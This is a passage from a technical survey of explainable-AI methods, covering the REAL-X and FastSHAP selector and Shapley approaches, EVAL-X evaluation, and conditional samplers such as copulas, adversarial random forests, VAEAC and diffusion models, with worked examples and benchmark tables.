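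A real network has to approximate a conditional distribution for every subset of features. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, count this as one of REAL-X's main drawbacks, since the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. Masking each feature with probability 0.5 makes the problem more serious for images. With 784 pixels, a random mask leaves 392 visible on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A selection of 50 pixels is about 24 standard deviations below that average, so training will practically never include a mask that sparse. The guarantee covers such selections in theory, but the predictor has to extrapolate to them.

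The ideal predictor is the same for any mask distribution in which every subset can occur and the mask is independent of the row, so someone who expects small selections can train more often on masks that keep few features. The token that marks a hidden feature can also vary. *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (2023), which explains a model that predicts a life-threatening form of heart failure, gives the network a value and a separate indicator for each feature. When a feature is hidden, the value becomes 0 and the indicator becomes −1, so that a missing value can't be confused with a measured zero.

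### Training the selector

The selector outputs a probability $p_i(x)$ for each feature, and a random draw with these probabilities gives the selection $s$. The selector's objective is

$$\max_\beta \; E_{x,y}\, E_{s_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i(x))} \bigl[\log q_\theta(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda \|s\|_0\bigr],$$

where $\beta$ stands for the selector's parameters and $\|s\|_0$ is the number of selected features. The selector gains by choosing features that make the observed label likely under the masked predictor, and pays $\lambda$ for each one. The following table applies this to the coins with $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0$, so that the label is 1, and sets $\lambda$ to 0.1.

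| Selected features | Probability of label 1 | Log-likelihood | Minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| $a$ | 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.39 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.89 |
| $a$, $c$ | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 1 | 0 | −0.30 |

The best selection is $a$ and $c$, which is the correct explanation. Leaving out $c$ lowers the log-likelihood by 0.29 with random masks, but not at all in joint training. If $\lambda$ exceeds 0.29, however, REAL-X also drops $c$ and keeps only $a$. The penalty therefore strongly influences the explanation, and anyone judging a REAL-X explanation should ask how $\lambda$ was chosen.

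For real data, Jethani and colleagues used the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model with the full input. For synthetic data, they used the most accurate setting. Their published $\lambda$ for MNIST was 5. With a penalty of 5 per selected pixel, selecting any pixels would score worse than selecting none, because even a perfect prediction gains only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 over guessing among ten digits. The code presumably divides the count by the number of pixels, so the published values probably don't suit an implementation of the formula as printed.

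Because selections are discrete, the selector also needs a special gradient estimate. For example, a feature might have a keep probability of 0.5, with an objective of −0.5 if the selector keeps it and −0.6 if the selector drops it. Raising the keep probability then improves the expected objective at a rate of 0.1. The standard score-function gradient estimate uses one random draw. It divides the resulting objective by the probability of that draw and flips the sign if the feature was dropped, which gives −1.0 if the feature was kept and +1.2 if it was dropped. The average is correct, but each estimate is at least ten times too large in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign.

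Subtracting −0.55 from the objective before computing the estimates leaves their average unchanged and makes both exactly 0.1. REAL-X uses REBAR gradients, which use a smooth version of the selection, where a feature can be partly kept, to calculate the amount to subtract. A correction keeps the estimate right on average for all-or-nothing selections, so the smooth version reduces the noise without changing what the selector is trained to do.

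The published algorithm updates both the predictor and the selector on each batch of data. The predictor's update uses only random masks, so it doesn't depend on the selector. One can also finish training the predictor before starting on the selector, which performed similarly in Jethani and colleagues' tests. Training the predictor first seems better in practice, because one can check the predictor before anything depends on it and reuse it for several values of $\lambda$.

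REAL-X outputs a selection of features, although the selector's probabilities are easy to mistake for importance scores. A probability of 0.97 means that the feature almost certainly belongs in the set, but it doesn't measure how much the prediction would change without that feature. If two features are exact copies of each other, the best selection contains at most one of them, and the other can get a probability near zero even though it carries the same information. Shapley values would divide the credit between them.

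As described so far, REAL-X explains the label. To explain a model $f$ instead, one replaces the observed label with the model's class probabilities $f_y(x)$ in both objectives, so that the log-likelihood becomes

$$\sum_y f_y(x) \log q_\theta(y \mid m(x, s)).$$

This version needs no labels, only inputs and the model's outputs for them. L2X already worked this way, using the model's probabilities as its target.

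### From a masked predictor to Shapley values

Someone who wants scores can keep the masked predictor and replace the selector. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a network that returns the Shapley values of all an input's features in one run. It first trains a masked predictor on the model's outputs. In the Shapley formula, $v(S)$ is the masked predictor's prediction for the class of interest when only the features in $S$ are visible.

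Computing correct Shapley values for thousands of training examples would take far too long, so FastSHAP uses another description of them. Suppose one tries to approximate $v(S)$ by $v(\emptyset)$ plus the sum of one score $\phi_i$ for each visible feature. The scores with the smallest weighted squared error are the Shapley values, provided that they add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$ and that a subset of $k$ features has a weight proportional to

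$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\, k\, (d-k)}.$$

FastSHAP draws random inputs and random subsets with these weights and trains its network to reduce the squared error. If the scores don't add up to the correct total, it divides the difference equally among the features.

The model $f = x_1$ from the previous section shows why this works. At (2, 2), conditional sampling gave $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 2$, $v(\{2\}) = 1.8$ and $v(\{1, 2\}) = 2$. The two single-feature subsets have equal weights, so without the condition on the total, the best scores are 2 and 1.8. Their sum is 3.8, which exceeds the required total of 2 by 1.8. Subtracting 0.9 from each gives 1.1 and 0.9, the same conditional Shapley values found earlier by averaging over subsets.

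Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. They compared it with KernelSHAP, a standard method that solves the same least-squares problem separately for each input. On three of the datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 evaluations to match the accuracy of a single FastSHAP run, and the best alternative needed 200 to 500. They measured accuracy against the values KernelSHAP gave when run to convergence with the same $v$. The test therefore measures how well FastSHAP computes Shapley values from a given masked predictor, but it would not detect errors in that predictor.

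On images, the results depended on the measure. When the researchers removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, accuracy fell fastest with FastSHAP. When they kept only those pixels, KernelSHAP with a masked predictor did better than FastSHAP, with an average accuracy of 0.86 against 0.78 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. FastSHAP explained 1,000 of these photographs in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 460 minutes. But FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train, compared with 362 for KernelSHAP's masked predictor. By these figures, FastSHAP takes less time overall when there are more than about 720 images to explain. On Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, the threshold is about 125.

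Researchers in the cardiogenic shock study used the whole procedure. They trained a masked predictor by hiding features with probability 0.5, used FastSHAP to estimate Shapley values for 70 clinical features, and ranked the features by their average absolute value. The ranking relies on two trained approximations of the risk model, so a feature's surprising rank could come from the model or from either approximation.

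### Tests with a known answer

An explanation method that encodes the label in its selections will look accurate if it is evaluated with its own predictor. Training a new predictor on the selections, as the popular test ROAR does, doesn't solve the problem, because the new predictor can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues therefore introduced EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on the true labels with random masks, exactly like REAL-X's own, and never on any selector's choices. To evaluate a method, one feeds its selections to EVAL-X and measures how well EVAL-X predicts the label.

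The first tests used three synthetic datasets with eleven independent, normally distributed features. The sign of $x_{11}$, the control-flow feature, determines which formula generates the label. In S1, the label depends on the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ if $x_{11}$ is negative, and otherwise on the squares of $x_3$ to $x_6$. S2 and S3 combine these formulas with a third that uses $x_7$ to $x_{10}$. The training and test sets each had 10,000 rows.

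Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same gradients and penalty as REAL-X but trains both networks jointly. If REAL-X had done well only because of better optimisation, BASE-X would have done well too. Each cell in the table gives percentages for S1, S2 and S3.

| Method | Selected $x_{11}$ | Relevant features found | Selected features that are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98.4 / 96.7 / 93.5 | 10.7 / 6.3 / 2.6 |
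| INVASE | 41.1 / 47.2 / 37.6 | 80.6 / 80.4 / 86.3 | 1.3 / 3.1 / 1.1 |
| L2X | 24.3 / 31.2 / 61.5 | 78.5 / 81.1 / 81.0 | 22.0 / 20.2 / 19.0 |
| BASE-X | 35.0 / 24.5 / 27.2 | 84.7 / 75.6 / 83.5 | 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.1 |

BASE-X missed the control-flow feature about as often as the older methods, so joint training does cause the problem. REAL-X always found the feature but made more false selections than INVASE, up to about one in nine. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to work with random selections. For a doctor who wants to know what a risk estimate depends on, an unnecessary laboratory result is probably less harmful than a missing control-flow feature. But a false selection may be worse than a missed one for a geneticist who has to pay for an experiment on each selected gene.

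Comparing the methods by their own predictors' scores would have led to the wrong choice. On S1, INVASE's predictor had an AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.803, and REAL-X's had 0.782. Under EVAL-X, INVASE dropped to 0.740 and REAL-X only to 0.774. Still, predictive scores are not very sensitive to omitted control-flow features. In the coin example, EVAL-X would receive only $a$ or $b$ and give the correct label a probability of 0.75 every time. Its accuracy would be perfect, and only the log-likelihood would show that a feature was missing.

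Lemma 2 implies that a fully optimised joint method never selects $x_{11}$, yet INVASE selected it in almost half of all cases. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimisation. They attribute L2X's higher rate on S3 to its fixed number of features, which leaves spare places to fill. Ellinson and colleagues offer another explanation, which depends on using zero as the mask. A selector can show $x_{11}$ when it is negative and hide it when it is positive, and the predictor then learns that a zero means "positive". This hides $x_{11}$ in half of the cases without reducing accuracy. In 20 runs by Ellinson and colleagues on the same kind of data, INVASE selected $x_{11}$ about 51% of the time. When they added it by hand wherever it was missing, INVASE's selections included at least 99.8% of all relevant features, so omitting $x_{11}$ accounted for nearly all its misses.

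REAL-X always selected $x_{11}$ in other tests by Ellinson and colleagues and in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024), as it had in the original paper. Its rate of false selections on data generated like S1 varied, from 10.7% in the original paper to 15% in Ellinson and colleagues' tests and 41.9% in Oosterhuis and colleagues' tests. Because the rate varies this much with the implementation and settings, it has to be measured for each application, for example on synthetic labels.

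All of these tests assume that one network can learn the conditional probabilities for every subset. Eleven features have only $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ subsets, so Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each subset to check the single network. This isn't possible for an image with 784 pixels, where the assumption is also much harder to satisfy.

### Handwritten digits and chest X-rays

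For MNIST, Jethani and colleagues trained on 60,000 images and tested on 10,000. For the X-ray test, they took 5,600 chest images from a public collection, about half of them showing an enlarged heart, and used 5,000 for training and 300 for testing. Here the methods selected blocks of pixels. A radiologist diagnoses an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a good selection should include the edges of both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

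| Method | MNIST, own predictor | MNIST, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |
| Model with the full image | 97.8 | – | 78.0 | – |

Answering "1", the most common digit in the test set, for every image would score about the same as L2X's 11.4%. The pixel L2X selected contained almost no information apart from its position. BASE-X encoded some ones and sevens by selecting a few pixels or none at all. INVASE optimised poorly with so many features and selected much the same pixels for every digit. On the X-rays, all three joint methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 300 test images, the standard error of these accuracies is nearly three percentage points, too small to account for REAL-X's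 16-point lead.

The comparison puts L2X at a disadvantage, however. The researchers tried between 1 and 200 pixels and chose the smallest number that kept accuracy close to that of the full model. Because L2X can encode the digit in one pixel, they chose one. If L2X had selected 50 pixels, they might have contained more of the digit. But the rule looks sensible, and a user who followed it would have made the same choice.

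EVAL-X also somewhat favours REAL-X, because REAL-X trains its selector against the same kind of predictor. Even so, REAL-X lost seven points on MNIST when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor. Some of its selections probably suited quirks of the predictor it had trained with.

Two radiologists also compared the four methods' selections, which gave evidence that doesn't depend on any masked predictor. For each of 50 randomly chosen test X-rays, they saw the selections in random order and ranked them by whether each contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, with ties allowed. REAL-X came first nearly every time, with a mean rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

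This result is strong for a test with two judges and one disease, but it measures whether the selections make medical sense. If a network relied on a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays, an explanation that revealed this would rank poorly for sufficiency, even though an auditor would need it. A selector that outlined the heart on every image, regardless of the network's behaviour, would rank well. Medical sense was a reasonable criterion in this test because the target was the recorded diagnosis, but it would not be reasonable for auditing a model.

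Newer tests by Ellinson and colleagues give REAL-X some independent support. They used five methods to explain how a classifier distinguishes threes from eights, and only REAL-X and their own method consistently selected the arcs on the left that turn a 3 into an 8. REAL-X did worse on strongly correlated data. That test used real credit card records, whose features included customers' bills and payments in consecutive months, and labels generated by known formulas. On a combined measure of correct and false selections, REAL-X came last of three methods on five of the six formulas.

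Correlation between features makes this test partly unfair to REAL-X. If last month's bill is almost the same as this month's, either can replace the other with little loss of likelihood, but the score counts one of them as a mistake. Correlation also affected the other two methods, however. On two of the formulas, REAL-X found only about half of the relevant features. This is a concern for anyone planning to use it on financial or medical records with many repeated measurements.

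### What later selector-based explainers changed

Oosterhuis and colleagues found that REAL-X, too, can encode information in its selections, and changed the selector to prevent this. Their method, SUWR, reveals features step by step. It makes its first choice before receiving any feature values, so that choice follows the same rule for every input. Each later choice depends only on the values already revealed, and SUWR can't deselect a feature. The selector never has access to the features that stay hidden, so its selection can't carry information about them.

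In the coin example, SUWR would first reveal $c$ and then, depending on its value, $a$ or $b$. On the synthetic data, it learned to begin with the control-flow feature. For data like S1, 20.0% of its selections were false, less than half of REAL-X's rate in the same tests. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, its predictions from a few selected pixels or patches were more accurate than REAL-X's. REAL-X was also less accurate than a method that uses one fixed set of pixels for all images. SUWR's disadvantage is the computation needed to run the selector at every step, although it can reveal several pixels at a time.

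*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, IJCAI 2025) describes FEX, a method that doesn't use a masked predictor. FEX replaces the unselected parts of an image with zeros and feeds the result to the original model. The selector's reward is the model's probability for the class in question, divided by the number of parts kept. The original model doesn't change during training, so the two networks can't jointly learn to encode the class in the choice of parts. But the zeros create the off-distribution inputs that REAL-X avoids, and a selection can earn a high reward because the zeros happen to form a pattern that the model responds to.

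FEX explains 1,000 image predictions in 7 seconds, compared with FastSHAP's 11.6, but its accuracy is harder to judge. Pan and colleagues hid the highest-ranked parts of each image first and measured how well the classifier still did, averaged over the whole process. Lower is better on this measure, and FEX scored 0.36 against FastSHAP's 0.46 when both had trained on 50,000 images. When they hid the lowest-ranked parts first, higher was better, and FastSHAP was slightly ahead with 0.71 against 0.69. With 1.3 million training images, FEX did better on both measures, but FastSHAP was too slow for them to train on that many. Both measures also hide parts of the image from the original classifier, much as FEX's training does. FastSHAP's least-squares training uses no precomputed Shapley values, so Pan and colleagues are mistaken to count it as an advantage over FastSHAP that FEX can learn without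 scores from another explanation method.

Ellinson and colleagues return to joint training with Hide&Seek and change the mask instead. For each feature, the selector outputs a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\, \hat{x}_i,$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is a random draw of that feature from the data. Because a feature can be partly replaced, ordinary gradients work and the method needs neither REBAR nor reinforcement learning. The penalty for visible features starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so that the networks learn to predict before they have to economise. One run on the synthetic data took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Hide&Seek also had the best overall results, and its median rate for finding $x_{11}$ was 100%.

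The random draws make a code difficult because a fixed value no longer marks a feature as hidden. The draws come from each feature's marginal distribution, so the combinations can be unrealistic. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could in principle learn to recognise these combinations, but they found no sign of this in their tests with correlated features.

Partial replacement is a greater concern for binary features. With $m_i = 0.1$, mixing a feature that is either 0 or 1 with its replacement gives 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1, and each result corresponds to exactly one true value. The predictor can then recover the feature completely, even though Hide&Seek counts a feature as important only if its mask exceeds 0.5. The predictor can't do this with the normally distributed features in the synthetic tests, so those results offer little reassurance for data with many binary features,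 such as diagnoses or survey answers.

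## Sampling replacement values from a learned conditional model

REAL-X replaces the model being explained with a masked predictor, so the predictor's errors become part of the explanation, and each new model needs a new masked predictor. The other way to get the restricted prediction is to keep the original model and use a conditional sampler to draw replacement values for the removed features. The sampler learns only how the features vary together, and it gives the model complete inputs that resemble real data.

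### The procedure and its cost

For one input and one set of visible features, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a generative model to the features in the training data.
2. Keep the visible values fixed and draw $K$ sets of values for the removed features.
3. Run the original model on each of the $K$ completed inputs.
4. Average the outputs.

In the earlier notation, with $x_{\text{rest}}^{(k)}$ for the $k$-th draw, the estimate is

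$$\hat f_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x_{\text{rest}}^{(k)}\bigr).$$

The sampler must not condition on the label, because the replacements would then restore information that removal is meant to take out. It must also draw all the removed features together. If height and weight are both removed, sampling each one separately given only the visible age will produce implausible combinations, such as a tall person who weighs 45 kilograms.

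The average over $K$ draws has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the outputs divided by $\sqrt K$. In the toy model with the odd rule, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.55 when $x_1 = 2$ is visible and $x_2$ is removed. With 100 draws the standard error is 0.055, which is large compared with the score of 0.2 that $x_2$ should get. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 3,000 draws. About half of the variance comes from the odd rule, which applies to roughly one draw in 700. In 86% of runs with 100 draws, no draw triggers the rule, and in most of the others a single draw triggers it and raises the average by 0.1.

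More draws don't correct an error in the sampler. Suppose the sampler uses a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Its draws then have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the odd rule applies to 3.4% of them. As $K$ grows, the average converges to 3.94 instead of 3.8.

Running the original model takes most of the computation. Computing Shapley values from every set of features takes $N \times K \times (2^d - 2)$ runs for $N$ inputs, $d$ features and $K$ draws per set. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, explained 250 inputs with eight features and 250 draws per set, which required 250 × 250 × 254 = 15,875,000 runs. These took about 3 seconds for a linear model and 40 minutes for a random forest. A network that needs a millisecond per input would take 4.4 hours. With twenty features, a single input would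 need 262 million runs, so the sets must be sampled. Removing one feature at a time would take only 20 × 250 = 5,000 runs per input.

Someone who wants to compare several models trained on the same data can store the completed inputs and run each model on them.

### Normal distributions and copulas

The simplest sampler assumes that the features are jointly normal. One estimates their means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the training data. The removed features, given the visible ones, are then also normal, with mean and covariance

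$$\mu_{\text{rest}\mid S} = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S),$$

$$\Sigma_{\text{rest}\mid S} = \Sigma_{\text{rest},\text{rest}} - \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S,\text{rest}}.$$

The subscripts denote blocks of the covariance matrix. In the toy example, the formulas give a mean of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the values used before. The conditional covariance depends only on which features are visible, not on their values, so one can compute it once for each set of visible features and reuse it for every input.

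Many laboratory results and incomes are strongly skewed, and a normal sampler will give some patients negative concentrations. A Gaussian copula avoids this by assuming only that the dependence between features is normal. It converts each value to its rank in the data and then to the matching point on a normal curve. It then draws replacements on that scale with the formulas above and converts them back. For example, a visible value at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. If the draw for a removed feature is 1.28, the 90th percentile of a normal curve, the replacement is the 90th percentile of that feature in the data. Replacements therefore stay within the observed range of each feature. The conditional shuffling that Borgonovo and colleagues proposed relies on the same assumption.

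A Gaussian copula still can't represent every kind of dependence. It treats high and low values symmetrically, and it makes joint extremes too rare, which matters for features such as the losses of several banks in a crisis. Neither sampler handles categories directly, but one can convert them to numbers first.

In most of their simulations, Olsen and colleagues got the most accurate Shapley values from samplers of this kind. But the simulated features were normally distributed, so the samplers' assumption about the distribution was correct. When the features came from a skewed distribution, the normal sampler got worse, and the best method was again the one that assumed the true distribution.

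### Samplers made from data rows and trees

The empirical method avoids assuming a distribution by reusing training rows. It weights each row by how similar its visible features are to the input's, keeps the rows with the largest weights, and copies their values for the removed features. This works when few features are visible, but with many, hardly any rows are similar, and accepting less similar ones makes the method more like marginal sampling.

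Conditional inference trees choose the rows differently. For each set $S$, a tree splits the training data on the visible features wherever a statistical test finds that they are related to the removed ones. For each draw, the sampler copies all the removed values from one random row in the input's leaf, so the values fit together. The method also accepts categorical features, but it needs a separate tree for every set. Olsen and colleagues didn't attempt it on census data with 14 features, which would have required 16,382 trees.

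An adversarial random forest only has to be fitted once for all feature sets. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The algorithm first makes fake data by shuffling each column separately, which destroys all dependence between features, and trains a random forest to tell real rows from fake ones. To do this, the trees must split the data in ways that capture the dependence. The algorithm then generates better fake rows from the forest's leaves and trains a new forest to tell these from the real rows, repeating until the forest does no better than guessing. The features are then roughly independent within each leaf, so a separate one-dimensional distribution for each feature in each leaf is enough to describe the data.

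To condition on the visible values, the sampler reweights each leaf by how likely those values are in it. Suppose two leaves each hold half of the data, and the patient's blood pressure has a density of 0.03 in the first leaf and 0.01 in the second. The first leaf then gets a weight of 0.75, so three quarters of the draws for the removed features come from it. If a different set of features is visible, only the weights change.

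When the minimum leaf size is very small, the sampled values can barely vary, so removing a feature changes little and real effects become harder to detect. When it is very large, the sampler loses most of the dependence between features and approaches marginal sampling. In 10,000 simulated datasets with ten correlated features, Blesch and colleagues tested whether replacing a feature increased a model's loss. With a minimum of 20 rows per leaf, the test flagged irrelevant features about 5% of the time, as intended. Lowering this minimum somewhat reduced both false alarms and power, and raising it somewhat increased both. The test doesn't account for errors in the forest's estimate of the distribution, so the false alarm rate may not be 5% on other data.

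Because conditioning takes little compute, one can also measure how much a feature adds to a few chosen others. Blesch and colleagues did this for a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature was among the most important features under simple shuffling, but conditioning on the season alone drastically reduced its importance. Hooker and colleagues had found the same drop on bicycle data by training a new model after shuffling, but a conditional sampler requires no retraining.

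### Neural samplers that accept any mask

A variational autoencoder has an encoder network, which turns a row into a distribution over a few hidden numbers $z$, and a decoder network, which turns a draw of $z$ back into a row. Using it to remove features requires an additional masked encoder, which estimates $z$ from the visible features alone. VAEAC (variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning) works this way and handles every set of visible features with one model.

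Frye and colleagues built a similar sampler for their on-manifold Shapley values. With $q$ for the full encoder, $r$ for the masked encoder and $p$ for the decoder, training maximises

$$E_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\bigr),$$

plus a term that keeps the distribution of $z$ smooth. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction of the row. The second pulls the masked encoder's guess towards what the full encoder finds when nothing is missing. When the visible features leave several possibilities open, the masked encoder has to spread its guess over all of them, and this spread produces the variety among the draws.

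To draw replacements, one runs the masked encoder on the visible values, draws $z$ and decodes it. Frye and colleagues' decoder draws each feature independently given $z$, so all the dependence between removed features has to pass through $z$, and its size matters. They chose this size and the other settings by how well the finished sampler predicted the explained model's output. A sampler tuned this way depends partly on that model, so anyone reusing it for a different model should check the settings again.

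VAEAC handles both categorical and numerical features, and it did very well in Olsen and colleagues' simulations with skewed features. It suits data with too many features for separate trees and a distribution too irregular for a copula. But training on real data was slow, taking up to 40,000 passes through the training set.

Diffusion models are an alternative. They learn to remove noise from data in small steps, so they can turn pure noise into a realistic row or image. *DiffPuter* (2024), which fills gaps in tables, uses a diffusion model for conditional sampling without training it for that purpose. At each step, it sets the visible entries to their true values plus that step's level of noise, and the model denoises only the missing entries, using the visible ones as context. The paper proves that the result is a draw from the model's own conditional distribution, so its accuracy depends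 on how well the model has learned the data. The method is also slow for explanations. With 50 steps per draw, 100 draws need 5,000 runs of the diffusion model for each set of visible features, in addition to the runs of the explained model.

### Images and text

PredDiff, which Zintgraf and colleagues applied to image networks in 2017, moves a small window across the image, replaces the pixels inside it with plausible values sampled based on the surrounding pixels, and records how the prediction changes. Covert and colleagues classify it as conditional sampling with one feature removed at a time. It therefore misses redundant evidence, such as one of a cat's ears when the other is still visible.

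FIDO (Chang et al., 2019) learns a probability of replacement for each pixel. It searches for the smallest region whose replacement changes the classification, or the smallest region that preserves the classification when everything else is replaced. A generative in-painting network generates the replacement pixels. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) uses a diffusion model to explain a network that predicts lung cancer risk. Its in-painting starts from the masked image rather than pure noise.

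If in-painting replaces a dog's nose and leaves the rest of the head, a good conditional sampler paints another nose. The prediction barely changes, so the nose gets a low score, although the network may well respond to it. This is the correct restricted prediction, since the nose adds little information to the rest of the head. An in-painter trained to erase objects would fill the gap with fur or background, and the score would instead measure how the prediction changes when the dog has no nose.

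For text, a masked language model such as BERT can act as the sampler, because it is trained to predict hidden words from context. For a single hidden word, it returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so one can average the classifier's outputs over the likely words, weighted by probability, without random draws. Suppose the input to a sentiment classifier is "The film was great" and the last word is hidden. The language model gives "good" a probability of 0.7 and "bad" 0.3. If the classifier returns 0.95 and 0.05 for the two versions, the restricted prediction is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. With several hidden words, the language model returns separate probabilities for each position, and drawing the words independently can combine "New York" and "San Francisco" into "San York". To avoid this, one has to draw the first word, insert it, and run the model again for the next.

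### Samplers and masked predictors compared

The correct restricted prediction is unknown for real data, so comparisons need an indirect measure. Frye and colleagues use the squared difference between the full prediction $f(x)$ and the estimate $\hat f_S(x_S)$, averaged over inputs and sets. It splits into two parts:

$$E\bigl[(f(x) - \hat f_S)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(f_S - \hat f_S)^2\bigr] + E\bigl[(f(x) - f_S)^2\bigr].$$

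The last term doesn't depend on the method. It reflects the uncertainty that remains when only the visible features are known, so the error can't reach zero. A lower error still means the estimate is closer to the restricted prediction $f_S$.

By this measure, Frye and colleagues' masked predictor beat their sampler on all four datasets:

| Data | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampler | Masked predictor |
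|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, so the researchers could estimate the lowest possible error, 0.0436, from matching rows. Marginal sampling exceeded this minimum by 0.0198, the sampler by 0.0100 and the masked predictor by 0.0005. Compared with marginal sampling, the sampler removed only about half of the avoidable error, and the masked predictor removed nearly all of it. The masked predictor also varied less between training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision.

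Training a masked predictor minimises this error directly, while a sampler has to model all the features well, including aspects that the explained model ignores. This comparison therefore favours the masked predictor, but it is fair if one needs only the restricted prediction.

Olsen and colleagues found the opposite. On all five of their datasets, VAEAC beat a masked network modelled on Frye and colleagues' design. The next table shows the errors for several methods. These errors aren't comparable across columns or with the previous table, because the explained models differ. "Separate" means training a new regression for every set of visible features to predict the explained model's output.

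| Method | Abalone, numeric features | Abalone, all features | Diabetes | Wine | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Normal sampler | 1.349 | – | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | – | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Conditional trees | 1.393 | 1.424 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Masked network, out-of-range constant | 1.244 | 1.320 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
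| Masked network, zeros and indicators | 1.169 | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.136 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

On the wine and census data, the masked network in Frye and colleagues' style did worse than marginal sampling, so a masked predictor can fail badly. This may be partly because it trained on small, medium and large sets about equally often, while Olsen and colleagues' measure counts every set once, and most sets are medium-sized. With 14 features, 82% of the sets have five to nine visible features, but only about a third of the training sets did. Olsen and colleagues also skipped tuning the networks on real data to save time.

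Their own masked network hid each feature with probability 0.5, as REAL-X does, and processed each row twice, the second time with the opposite features hidden. It did better on all five datasets and beat VAEAC on one. The gap between the two masked networks is often larger than the gap between a sampler and a masked predictor, so how a masked predictor is trained seems to matter more than whether it is chosen over a sampler.

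A poor assumption can make a sampler inaccurate too. Olsen and colleagues also tried one based on the Burr distribution, which allows skewed features, but its error on the wine data was 0.202, again worse than marginal sampling.

The best method for the wine data was a separate random forest for each set of features, and the explained model was also a random forest. Olsen and colleagues recommend matching the regression to the explained model in this way. A smooth regression poorly reproduces the stepwise changes in a forest's output. If the distribution of the features is nearly known, they recommend a sampler that assumes that distribution. Otherwise, they recommend a generative sampler or separate regressions.

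Fitting separate regressions becomes impractical as features are added. The random forests for the census data took 98 days of CPU time. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reduces the computing time with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN receives the training rows and the new inputs together and predicts the missing column in one run, so it needs no training for each new set of visible columns. The visible columns are the inputs, and the explained model's output is the column to predict. TabPFN had the lowest error on three of the five datasets. On the version of the abalone data with all features, it took four minutes on a GPU, while VAEAC took twelve hours of CPU time.

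On the wine data, however, TabPFN's error was 0.129 against the random forests' 0.071, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it isn't the best method. TabPFN also did poorly as a single masked predictor for all feature sets. It accepts missing values, but the newer versions had errors of about 5 to 6.5 on the numeric abalone data when the researchers only marked whole columns as missing. Giving it examples with the same columns missing reduced the error to about 1.2.

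*ExplainerPFN* attempts to estimate feature importance without access to the explained model. This is possible in principle for conditional Shapley values, because they depend only on the model's outputs for realistic inputs, so a large enough table of inputs and recorded predictions would determine them. Marginal Shapley values also depend on outputs for unrealistic inputs, which no such table contains.

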